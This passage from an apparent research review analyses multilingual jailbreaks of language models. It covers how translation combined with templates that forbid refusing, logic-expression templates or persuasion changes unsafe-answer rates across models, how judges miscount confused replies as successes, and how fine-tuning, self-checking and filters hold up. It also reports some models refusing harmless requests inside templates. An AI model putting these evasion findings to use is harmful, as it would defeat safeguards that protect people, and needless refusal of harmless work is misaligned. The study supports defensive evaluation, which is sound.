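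If the researchers translated the template, a bad translation could have affected the results on both benchmarks. Translation quality can't fully explain the Turkish results, though, because the Turkish prompts succeeded 44.0% of the time on Sonnet 4 and 91.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. The effect of language also depends on the model. Ranking the ten languages by this template's success rate gives almost unrelated orders for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, with a calculated rank correlation of only 0.18. For example, Bengali is at the top for GPT-4o and third from the bottom for Sonnet 4.

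### The logic template

On GPT-4o, the success rate of the logic template varied much less between languages than that of the template with rules against refusing. The logic template succeeded 61.0% of the time in English, and between 44.0% (Spanish) and 65.0% (Arabic) across all ten languages. On the same requests, the template with rules against refusing ranged from 5.0% to 82.0%.

One possible reason is that GPT-4o resisted the rules template in English but had little resistance to the logic template in any language. In English, the rules template got unsafe answers from GPT-4o only 15.0% of the time, even though it had been optimised for that model, compared with 94.5% or more on three of the open models. If that resistance came from training on English examples, as may have happened with GPT-4, translating the rules template could have removed it, while translation would have made less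 difference to the logic template.

Other models did not show the same evenness across languages. On Qwen2.5-7B, the logic template succeeded 80.0% of the time in English and 12.0% in Swahili. On Sonnet 4, it mostly failed, and its highest success rate was 29.5%, in Swahili. Sonnet 4 usually explained why the action was dangerous, and sometimes explained how to read the logical expression instead.

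Even GPT-4o's modest differences between languages may not be due entirely to the language. When Atil and colleagues replaced the predicate names with synonyms, its HarmBench rate changed by 15.5 points in English, 25.5 in Bengali and 30.0 in Telugu. The gap between its highest and lowest rates across languages was only 21 points. Translating a predicate name also means choosing a word, and that choice could have produced much of the gap.

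### Does better comprehension help the template?

Atil and colleagues compared how languages ranked for safety across the models. English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe with the logic template. Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests and the safest with both templates. Their explanation is that models understand high-resource languages better, so they are better at following strange prompts in those languages, and their safety training doesn't cover such prompts well.

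The researchers ran a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in eight of the ten languages, which gives a rough measure of comprehension. The next table shows each model's score alongside its HarmBench unsafe rates. Each of the last three columns gives two averages calculated from the published results, first for the high-resource languages, including English, and then for the low-resource ones.

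| Model | Test score, English → Swahili | No template | Rules against refusing | Logic template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 75% | 4.1% → 3.3% | 22.5% → 25.5% | 8.4% → 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87% → 73% | 4.1% → 5.8% | 21.4% → 52.7% | 56.1% → 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81% → 59% | 11.0% → 40.2% | 42.9% → 84.8% | 60.1% → 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% → 40% | 10.8% → 49.7% | 92.9% → 71.2% | 64.5% → 37.5% |
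| Qwen2.5-14B | 79% → 39% | 3.8% → 30.2% | 97.3% → 80.7% | 53.5% → 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 35% | 14.1% → 36.3% | 94.9% → 72.0% | 69.5% → 27.2% |

The explanation fits the bottom three models well. They scored 40% or less in Swahili, and both templates were less effective on them in low-resource languages. The logic template is the better evidence because the rules template already succeeded more than 90% of the time in high-resource languages, so its success rate had far more room to fall than to rise.

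The explanation fits the top three models much less well. Low-resource languages about doubled the success of the rules template on Llama-3.1-70B and more than doubled it on GPT-4o. On Sonnet 4, both templates did slightly better in the low-resource languages. The first half of the explanation, that high-resource languages are safer for plain requests, holds for all four open models, but resource level made almost no difference to plain requests on the two commercial ones.

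Sonnet 4 in English is the clearest exception. It had the highest test score in the table, so it should have followed the rules template best, but the template reduced its unsafe rate from 6.0% to zero. Atil and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 usually resisted formatting tricks in English, and they give an example of a request it refused in English but answered in Turkish with the same template. Understanding a template can evidently help a model recognize an attack as well as follow the template.

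### Refusal and comprehension together

A template works only if the model understands it and then fails to refuse. Changing the language can weaken both comprehension and refusal, so a simple explanation is that the result depends on which one it weakens more.

If the model resists the template in English but reads the other language well, weaker refusals in that language should produce compounding. This fits GPT-4o in Bengali and Sonnet 4 in Swahili. If the template already overcomes nearly every refusal in English, switching languages can barely raise the success rate and can make the template harder to follow, as with Qwen2.5-7B in Telugu. The logic template on GPT-4o would be a case where the language doesn't much change either the refusals or the model's ability to follow the template.

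The result also depends on what remains of the request when the model fails to follow the template. A template that adds rules against refusing leaves the request intact, so a model that misses the rules can still answer it. In Telugu, Qwen2.5-7B answered 47.5% of requests without a template and 58.0% with these rules added. If the template worked as well as in English whenever the model followed it, these rates would mean that the model followed it for only about a fifth of the requests. The logic template replaces the request with an expression, so a model that can't read the expression has no plain request to answer.

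The HarmBench results fit this difference between the templates. The rules produced fewer unsafe answers than the plain request in only two of the 60 model-language pairs, GPT-4o in Turkish and Sonnet 4 in English. The logic template did so in eight pairs, all with open models in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. For Qwen2.5-7B in Telugu, it lowered the unsafe rate from 47.5% to 19.0%.

But this account doesn't explain some of the largest differences. GPT-4o scored 76% in Bengali and 73% in Swahili on the knowledge test, and its unsafe rates for plain requests were also close, at 8.0% and 5.5%. With the rules, those rates rose to 82.0% and 37.5%. Under the same template, Llama-3.1-70B gave unsafe answers 47.5% of the time in English and 77.0% in Chinese, but only 23.5% in Spanish and German, both of which it reads well. The logic template succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B in Telugu only 19.0% of the time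 on HarmBench but 77.7% on AdvBench. If the AdvBench figure is right, the model's poor Telugu is unlikely to explain the low HarmBench figure.

I think the account's main weakness is that it is too easy to fit to a result after the fact. A rise in the rate can be explained by refusal weakening more than comprehension, and a fall by the opposite. Knowledge scores don't separate the two explanations, because models also tend to give more unsafe answers to plain requests in the languages where they score worse. Atil and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.70 between knowledge scores and the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests. Putting harmless requests in the same templates would be a better test, since a model that answers them has shown it can follow the prompt. Wei and colleagues ran such a control for their encodings, but Atil and colleagues didn't run one for their languages.

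### Newer models and languages

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, and the 2026 studies each repeat only part of this design. *IndicSafeEval* covers all four cells, but it uses persuasive framing instead of a template and tests only small open models. The table gives the success rate for plain requests first, then the average over six kinds of persuasion. The English averages with persuasion are calculated from the paper's results for each kind.

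| Language | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.0% → 85.4% | 37.7% → 77.9% | 27.0% → 67.3% |
| Bengali | 39.3% → 81.7% | 36.7% → 80.0% | 57.0% → 68.7% |
| Hindi | 33.0% → 75.3% | 40.0% → 78.3% | 51.7% → 71.6% |
| Marathi | 35.7% → 74.6% | 41.7% → 79.0% | 63.7% → 71.1% |
| Punjabi | 61.0% → 64.0% | 35.3% → 73.5% | 60.7% → 65.1% |

Persuasion added 40 to 46 points in English, about as much as in any of the Indian languages and often far more. No combination beat the English persuasive prompts by more than about four points. This is roughly what the simple account predicts for models on which persuasion usually works in English.

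In Punjabi, persuasion added 38 points to the success rate on Qwen3-8B but only 3 on Gemma3-4B and 4 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma3-4B, Punjabi had the highest success rate for plain requests and the lowest with persuasion, so the language may have weakened both the model's refusals and the effect of persuasion. The success rates for plain requests are high partly because the questions include political lobbying, which the models answered almost every time in any language.

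The simple explanation does not easily account for Qwen3-Next's results as a tool-using agent in Telugu. Talokar and colleagues found that each new plan from their adversary was 0.44 to 0.74 times as likely to succeed in Telugu as in English (95% interval), yet the model scored 76.2 on harmless tasks in Telugu and 79.2 in English. They suggest that imperfect tool use was the main reason, but if so, it was not evident in the harmless-task scores.

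The amount of training text in a language is also a poor guide to how well a model understands it. Afrikaans and Swahili have the same share of CommonCrawl, 0.0095%. When Marx and Dunaiski ran an automated multi-turn attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku, it succeeded 52.7% of the time in English, 60.0% in Afrikaans and 41.8% in Swahili. The test used only 55 conversations per language, so Afrikaans and Swahili differed from English by just four and six conversations, but Afrikaans was also close to English on most of the other models. Akinode and colleagues, who did not use a template, also found that models gave off-target answers much more often in Amharic than in Hausa, which has a comparable amount of resources.

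Two models can respond very differently in the same language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) compared two models and found gaps of up to 31 percentage points between them in Swahili. It also reports that safeguards against jailbreaks were generally weaker outside English. Japanese and Korean were among the worst languages for at least one of the models, although neither is low-resource.

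*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tests eight open models on harmful and harmless requests placed inside jailbreak templates in dozens of languages. The harmless requests serve as a control, which Atil and colleagues lacked. The harmful requests refer to local groups, events or institutions. The table gives the average over languages, first without a template and then with one.

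| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 12.2% → 31.8% | 10.2% → 5.3% |
| Apertus-70B | 6.0% → 30.9% | 5.3% → 6.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.8% → 24.6% | 25.1% → 8.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.6% → 10.3% | 7.7% → 26.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 11.9% → 16.6% | 4.6% → 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% → 2.0% | 3.2% → 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3% → 0.2% | 31.8% → 56.0% |
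| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1% → under 0.1% | 3.5% → 31.1% |

The figures with and without a template cover different numbers of prompts, so the small differences mean little. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared matched requests, they found that the templates helped on Apertus and Llama but did not clearly help on Olmo or Qwen.

Five of the eight models refused harmless requests far more often inside a template, probably because they were reacting to the template itself. The three Apertus models did not show this large increase, and the templates raised their rates of harmful answers the most. As with Sonnet 4 in English, the result seems to depend on whether the model treats the template as a warning sign, which neither a knowledge test nor the refusal rate for plain requests measures. It is still unclear whether models do this less often outside English, because Neuwinger and colleagues wrote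 the localised harmful requests only in other languages and have no English result for comparison.

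## Whether a counted success is a usable answer

The measured interaction between translation and a template depends on what the judge counts as a success. The simplest judge counts any reply that contains no refusal phrases. In English this is often a fair approximation, because a model that doesn't refuse usually answers. In a language that the model reads poorly, many replies are neither refusals nor answers, and this judge counts them all as successes. A stricter judge requires an answer that is relevant and specific enough to use.

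### Two judges, one set of replies

Suppose researchers send 100 harmful requests to a model under each of the four conditions and get these invented results.

| Condition | Refusals | Confused or off-topic replies | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no template | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| English, template | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Other language, no template | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Other language, template | 30 | 10 | 60 |

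A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success gives rates of 2% with neither technique, 40% with each technique alone and 70% with both. If the gains were additive, the combination would reach 40 + 40 − 2 = 78%, so it falls 8 points short. A stricter judge that counts only usable answers gives 2% with neither technique, 40% with one alone, 5% with the other alone and 60% with both. The additive prediction is then 43%, which the combination exceeds by 17 points. Both judges scored the same 400 replies, so whether the gains appear more or less than additive depends on how success is counted.

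The judges disagree only because of the confused replies, which the first judge counts as successes. Adding the template in the other language raised usable answers by 55 but cut confused replies from 35 to 10, so the first judge's success rate rose by only 30 points. The signs can also swap. If the combined prompt had produced 10 refusals, 60 confused replies and 30 usable answers, the first judge's scores would have shown compounding of 12 points and the second's a shortfall of 13.

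Something like the original example may have happened in MultiJail. GPT-4 gave fewer invalid responses in low-resource languages once Deng and colleagues added the English template, and they didn't count invalid responses as unsafe. If they had, and if GPT-4's English responses were almost never invalid, its unsafe rate in those languages would have exceeded the additive prediction by about 2 points instead of about 7.

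### Compliance and the quality of answers

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, developed a judge that scores both willingness to answer and the quality of the answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply with no relevant content counts as a refusal under the instructions, so a confused reply scores zero.

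One study compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the study's own judge overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search also ranked jailbreak methods poorly, with a correlation of −0.39 between its ranking and the human one on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Souly and colleagues also revisited a result from Yong and colleagues, who had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic and printed the beginning of one answer. When Souly and colleagues repeated the request that had produced that answer, the replies began in much the same way but contained nothing useful. The beginning of an answer can therefore be misleading, though one request isn't enough to tell how many of the other successes were also useless.

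Some jailbreaks may make answers worse even when the model doesn't refuse. To test this, Souly and colleagues applied 37 methods to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safeguards, and to harmless knowledge questions for GPT-4o. Neither model was likely to refuse, so any drop in quality would come mainly from the method. The methods that got the fewest refusals from safety-trained models tended to lower quality the most in both tests. Part of this pattern may come from the measurement, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases. A method that merely confused the models would have produced poor answers that didn't count as refusals.

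In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured answer quality more directly. They made models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then used jailbreaks to get responses and checked whether these were correct. On the hardest competition mathematics, translating the questions cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by more than 40%. Methods with similar success rates could differ greatly in accuracy, so a high success rate did not show that the answers were good.

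Jailbreaks may reduce accuracy less on stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, none of which used translation. The average loss of accuracy fell from 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% on Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement in larger versions of Llama 3.1.

### The same translation attack under three judges

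*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, shows how much the choice of judge can matter for translation attacks. The researchers tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 requests from AdvBench, or 150 request-model cases per attack. For the translation attack, they translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and the replies back into English. Some judges assessed one reply per case and others assessed all four. A case counted as a success if the judge accepted at least one reply it assessed.

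The first judge searched for refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, which assessed one reply that a separate program had selected. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which scored replies using the StrongREJECT instructions, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table pools the results for the three models.

| Prompt | Refusal phrases | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
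|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged English request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Translated request | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction template | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Whether translation appeared to help depended on the judge. It was the most successful of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the least successful under the third. Its success rate under the third judge was also lower than that of the unchanged English requests, although translation had four chances at each request.

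Vicuna's replies explain much of the gap. The phrase search counted all 50 of its translated requests as successes, and the classifier counted 40. The researchers read the 50 replies selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so at least 21 of the classifier's successes were not answers. The researchers think Vicuna probably treated the requests as translation tasks. It may also have repeated some requests in the original language, which would look the same after software translated the replies into English.

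The study didn't test translation and a template together, but its separate rates give an additive prediction that a combination would have to beat to count as compounding. For translation and the science-fiction template, that prediction is 149% under the phrase search, so even a combination that always succeeded would fall short. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, the prediction is 32%, so a combination that did no better than the template alone, at 37.3%, would count as compounding.

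The third judge may be wrong. The researchers never checked its accuracy on translated replies, and poor translation could have made a usable answer look vague. Their best check comes from a separate test in which Llama 2 answered each unchanged English request 100 times. The phrase search found at least one success for every request, the third judge found one for 50% of requests, and a person reading informally found one for about 42%. This supports the third judge over the phrase search in English, but it is weak evidence of this judge's accuracy in Zulu or Guarani.

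### How much carries over to stronger models

Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, all three models are small, and the researchers say they can't generalize their results to deployed systems. A stronger model is less likely to mistake a harmful request for a translation exercise. The 93-point gap between judges is therefore a poor guide to current commercial models, but a counted success may still not be a usable answer.

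The results from Akinode and colleagues show this for much stronger models, because their labels separate refusals, harmful answers and off-target replies. Adding the rates of harmful answers and off-target replies gives the success rate that a judge would report if it checked only whether the model refused. The table compares English with the average of six African languages, without any added attack.

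| Model | Harmful answers, English → African languages | All replies except refusals (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% → 9.3% | 9.3% → 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% → 2.4% | 24.0% → 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% → 10.8% | 16.8% → 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 19.3% → 20.1% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a judge that looked only for refusals would report a 22-point increase in successes, while harmful answers barely changed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the two measures move in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 shows an increase on both, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally. Gemini also gave off-target replies to 21.9% of the English requests, which it could surely read, so some of those replies were probably cautious ways of not answering rather than signs of confusion.

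Akinode and colleagues also tried an automated attack that changes characters in the prompt until the model complies. The attack generally produced more harmful answers and fewer off-target replies. A judge that already counted off-target replies as successes would miss part of this effect.

### When judges make more mistakes in some languages

A judge with a sensible definition of success still makes mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives a formula for their effect on a success rate:

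reported rate = (true-positive rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If both rates are the same in all four conditions, the reported additive interaction is the true one multiplied by the difference between the two rates. For example, a judge with rates of 90% and 10% would shrink a 10-point interaction to 8 points, but it couldn't create an interaction where none existed.

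This protection disappears if the judge's accuracy depends on the language. If it counts more failures as successes outside English, it will inflate the score for translation alone more than the score for translation with a successful template, because translation alone leaves more failures to miscount. Truly additive gains will then look less than additive.

Judges' reliability does seem to vary by language. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label a total of 1,500 replies. Their GPT-4.1 judge agreed with the human majority 79.8% of the time in Swahili, but only 57.8% in Igbo and 57.0% in Amharic. Newer judges raised average agreement only a little, from 65.1% with GPT-4.1 to 69.5% with Gemini 3.5 and 68.2% with Claude Opus 5.

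Agreement between two model judges, as in Addagada's experiment, can't rule out this problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges across several languages or in low-resource ones, and found that most relied on a single judge and only one paper combined the verdicts of several.

The definition of success can matter more than the choice of judge. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the same Llama-3-8B replies to MultiJail requests. In Swahili, GPT-4o labelled 129 replies unsafe and 94 invalid, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 133 unsafe and 71 invalid. Changing the judge barely changed the unsafe count, but counting invalid replies as successes would raise the Swahili total by more than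 half with either judge. It would add nothing in English, where neither judge labelled any replies invalid.

Atil and colleagues reported only the unsafe rates, not the share of invalid replies. GPT-4o's 5% unsafe rate in Turkish with the rules template could therefore reflect refusals, incoherent replies or both.

### Translation quality and native speakers

A strict judge doesn't count confused replies as successes, but the resulting low success rates are easy to mistake for safety. Marx and Dunaiski studied this problem in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They started from a public set of 537 English conversations in which people had led models to harmful answers over several messages. These attacks don't use a fixed template, but they raise the same question about low success rates in other languages.

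They machine-translated the conversations and compared back-translations with the originals on three quality measures. They kept only conversations that scored more than one standard deviation above their language's average on all three, which left 55. The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. In English, the rate of harmful responses ranged from 52.7% for Claude to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

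Native speakers then corrected the first message of each conversation and continued the conversation for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies. The English conversations had human testers too.

| Language | Automated | Human testers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
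| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |
| Overall | 59.8% | 75.8% | +16.0 |

Marx and Dunaiski attribute the low automated success rates in Xhosa and Zulu to poor translation rather than stronger safety. They cite a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 between success and translation quality. Models also gave more unrelated or garbled replies in those two languages. In their separate single-message test, language also affected the mix of harmful, harmless and unrelated replies, but its effect on harmful replies alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

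The evidence that translation quality is the main cause is weaker than it looks from these numbers. A correlation this high is unlikely for individual yes-or-no outcomes, so it probably compares averages for a handful of languages. Zhang and colleagues looked at individual prompts and found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in their measure of language-related bias, though it probably accounted for some extreme cases.

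The human tests also changed much more than the translation, since success rose in English too. The gap between English and Xhosa grew from 27 points to 30, whereas Xhosa and Zulu should have moved closer to English if bad translation had been the main obstacle. The starting conversations may also favour English, because people wrote them in English and the dataset included only those that worked.

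The overall increase is also somewhat inflated. The automated averages cover all seven models, but the human testers used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. That left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest automated rate in English. The automated average of 59.8% also gives every language equal weight, and the human average of 75.8% would fall to 72.1% if it were calculated the same way.

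The results are a good reason not to conclude from a low automated success rate that a model is safe. Success in Zulu ranged from 29% to 79% depending on the tester, so a fluent and skilled attacker might do far better than a machine-translated script. Swahili had only one tester, so its one-point increase is weak evidence that people can't improve on automation in that language.

A low rate of harmful answers that comes from confusion may also rise as models learn the language. On requests written for African settings, Grok-3 gave harmful answers in Amharic 13.1% of the time and off-target replies about 50% of the time. For the newer Grok-4.3, Akinode and colleagues found harmful answers 18.4% of the time and off-target replies about 27% of the time. Newer models generally did better on both measures, but Grok-4.3 was more likely than Grok-3 both to engage with a request and to answer it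 harmfully.

*SpeechJBB* (2026) used harmless requests to distinguish confusion from safety in models that respond to speech. When speakers mixed two languages, the models' compliance with harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, while their rate of harmful answers rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. The judge counted an answer as harmful only if it contained relevant harmful content, so poorer comprehension can't explain the rise. If both rates had fallen, confusion alone could have explained the drop in harmful answers.

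## Whether defences hold against the combination

If every language were as safe as English, a jailbreak template would still work as well as it does in English. On MultiJail, this would lower GPT-4's unsafe rate with the template only from 41% to 28%. Fixing a template only in English can leave a larger gap. For example, under the template with rules against refusing, Claude Sonnet 4 refused in English but often answered in Swahili.

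Several recent defences aim at the language gap. *MPO* (2025) measures how strongly a model prefers safe responses to unsafe ones in its dominant language, then trains it to have the same preference in other languages. It reports better safety on three families of open models with no loss of general multilingual ability. *English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model's English safety knowledge to protect other languages. Because such methods copy a model's English safety, they are unlikely to make it resist a template much better in other languages than it does in English.

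### Fine-tuning on translated refusals

Deng and colleagues designed a defence called Self-Defence, in which the model produces most of its own training data:

1. The developers supply a few English examples. Some pair an unsafe request with a refusal, and others pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer.
2. The model generates more English pairs of both kinds.
3. The model translates the pairs into each target language.
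4. The developers fine-tune the model on all the pairs together.

ChatGPT's fine-tuning data consisted of 50 English pairs, 15 unsafe and 35 ordinary, plus their translations into MultiJail's nine other languages, for a total of 500 pairs. Fine-tuning cut the average unsafe rate from 10.19% to 3.95% without the template, and from 80.92% to 60.00% with it. The drop in percentage points was larger with the template, but fine-tuning removed only 26% of the unsafe answers there, compared with 61% without it.

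The method's instructions for generating unsafe requests mention users who try to make the model role-play as an unrestricted assistant. But there were only 15 unsafe English examples, so the model can have seen very few requests of this kind.

Deng and colleagues then varied the share of unsafe pairs in the training data and tested each resulting model on 30 requests per language. They measured usefulness as average accuracy on two multilingual benchmarks, one on logical inference between sentences and one on common-sense questions.

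| Unsafe pairs in the training data | Safe responses, no template | Safe responses, template | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.33% | 37.00% | 46.67% |
| 30% | 93.00% | 34.00% | 41.39% |
| 70% | 95.33% | 69.00% | 40.83% |
| 100% | 97.67% | 83.67% | 35.28% |

In this smaller test, the 30% mixture used in the main experiment raised the safe rate for plain requests but not for combined prompts, where the rate was slightly lower than with no safety examples. Before any fine-tuning, ChatGPT had responded safely to 17.6% of the combined prompts in the full MultiJail test. Much of the improvement with the template may therefore have come from fine-tuning on ordinary questions, perhaps because it made the model less likely to take on a character. This comparison is only rough because the two tests used different numbers of requests.

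Responses to combined prompts became much safer at 70%, and usefulness barely changed between 30% and 70%. At 100%, accuracy on the inference benchmark fell to 23.33%, below the one in three expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped answering some of the questions properly. Deng and colleagues suggest that the refusals in the training data were too simple, and that fuller explanations might protect the model with less loss of usefulness.

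Li and colleagues report a much larger improvement from fine-tuning the smaller Vicuna v1.5. They chose 100 English questions, half of which had produced unsafe answers, and added the same questions in the study's eight other languages. They kept the model's safe answers for training and wrote refusals to replace the rest. The average attack success rate fell from about 61% to 2.3%, a relative reduction of 96.2%.

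Li and colleagues drew the 100 training questions from the 365 they used for testing, and they describe no held-out questions. Memorising the training questions can't explain the whole result, since even if all the remaining failures were on the other 265 questions, the attack success rate on those would be only about 3%. But those questions cover the same eight topics and come from the same sources, so the result is weak evidence about how the defence handles unfamiliar requests.

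The result also provides little evidence about templates, because the experiment seems to have tested translation alone. The success rates before fine-tuning match those Li and colleagues had found without a template. The fine-tuned model still answered ordinary questions accurately, though more briefly. Li and colleagues give no refusal rate for borderline questions, although their set contains many of them.

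Safety training on one set of requests doesn't always carry over to another. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained three open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, using about 28,000 multilingual prompts from the XSafety dataset. Tests on a different dataset, MultiJail, showed that this training can make a model less safe.

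### Safety prompts and self-checking

A developer can also add safety instructions to the prompt without retraining the model. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary English safety prompt on the open model OpenChat-3.5. That prompt cut the success rate of plain AdvBench requests from 79% to 6% in English, but only from 57% to 54% in Irish. Optimising the prompt's internal representation using requests in five languages lowered the rates to 2% in English and 15% in Irish. These tests did not combine the translated requests with a jailbreak template.

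Atil and colleagues tested a self-checking prompt as a defence against the combination. The prompt has the model write an answer, label it safe or unsafe under a short list of guidelines, and revise it if it is unsafe. For GPT-4o on HarmBench, when the attack used the template with rules against refusing, this removed 96.7% of unsafe responses in English and 69.5% in Bengali.

Applying those percentages to the original unsafe rates gives all four cells with the defence in place.

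| GPT-4o | Neither | Template only | Bengali only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, no defence | 4.0% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 82.0% |
| HarmBench, self-checking (calculated) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| AdvBench, no defence | 0.2% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 92.5% |
| AdvBench, self-checking (calculated) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.3% |

On HarmBench, the template in English and plain requests in Bengali, tested separately, produced one unsafe answer in a total of 400 responses. Combining them produced 50 in 200. The pattern was the same on AdvBench, with more requests, so a defence can nearly eliminate both weaknesses when they are tested separately and still leave a large weakness to the combination.

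Self-checking can also protect a model against the combined attack. With Claude Sonnet 4 under the same template, it cut the rate of unsafe HarmBench answers in Swahili from 47.5% to zero and removed 99.6% of the unsafe answers on AdvBench.

On Llama-3.1-70B, self-checking raised the unsafe rate with the rules template in English from 47.5% to about 84.5%. In Bengali the rate barely changed, falling from 87.5% to 84.0%, so the gap between the languages disappeared because English became less safe. The English rate may have risen because the check begins by telling the model to write a full answer, which could add to the template's pressure to comply. Atil and colleagues conclude that self-checking works better on stronger models, including this one. That is true for its plain requests and the logic template, but not for the rules template.

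The language in which self-checking is least effective also depends on the template. With the logic template, self-checking removed 67.2% of GPT-4o's unsafe HarmBench answers in English and between 75% and 83% in the three low-resource languages. A developer who tested only this template might conclude that the defence works better in low-resource languages.

### Filters on answers

Atil and colleagues' other defence is a small classifier that reads the model's response and decides whether to block it. They trained it on Qwen2.5-7B's responses to plain HarmBench requests in all ten languages, then tested it on responses to both templates from all six models.

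They measured its accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of blocked items that were unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the filter blocked). The best versions scored 0.87 with the logic template and 0.89 with the rules template, but only 0.68 on other models' responses to plain requests. Atil and colleagues conclude that unsafe responses are easier to detect when the prompt contains a jailbreak.

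The difference may come mostly from how common unsafe responses were. One of the best versions for plain requests and the best version for the rules template both had a recall of 0.89. But about 15% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with about 64% for the rules template. When most responses are safe, even a modest rate of false alarms greatly lowers precision.

The scores are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 18 versions on each test. Many of the other versions did poorly with the rules template, although they tended to do better in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu than in the other languages. The results are still encouraging evidence for filtering answers, since the classifier was not trained on any responses to templates.

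### Filters on prompts

A filter can instead block a prompt before the model answers it. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) tested four such filters on MultiJail requests combined with jailbreak instructions. Two caught almost every prompt in one version of the combination, but all four did worse on another, and one filter's F1 score fell from 99.57% to 13.17%. One of the two strong filters also had a high rate of false alarms in low-resource languages on a separate dataset, so its near-perfect score on harmful prompts doesn't show that it could tell them from harmless ones.

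A newer filter, MLJailDe, is designed to recognise jailbreak prompts in any language. To train it, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, started with 300 jailbreak prompts and 300 harmless ones in English, and set aside a tenth of each for testing. They used a language model to translate the rest into ten low-resource languages, and discarded translations that had changed the meaning or no longer worked as intended. The final training set had 1,239 jailbreak prompts and 2,232 harmless ones in 11 languages.

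The detector turns each prompt into a list of numbers and learns to place prompts of the same class close together, whatever their language. For a prompt *i* and another prompt *p* of the same class, the training penalty is:

penalty = −log [exp(s(i, p) / 0.1) / Σ exp(s(i, j) / 0.1)]

Here *s* is the similarity between two prompts, and the sum runs over every other prompt *j* in the training batch. The penalty shrinks as *i* moves closer to *p* and further from prompts of the other class. Training averages this penalty over all same-class prompts and combines it with an ordinary classification penalty, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 respectively.

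On 660 test prompts, 60 in each language, MLJailDe reached an F1 score of 98.5%. Its mean over five runs was 97.3%. The mean is probably the better estimate, because the researchers also used the test prompts to compare training settings. GPT-5 scored 95.5% when just asked whether each prompt was safe. It caught nearly every jailbreak, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts.

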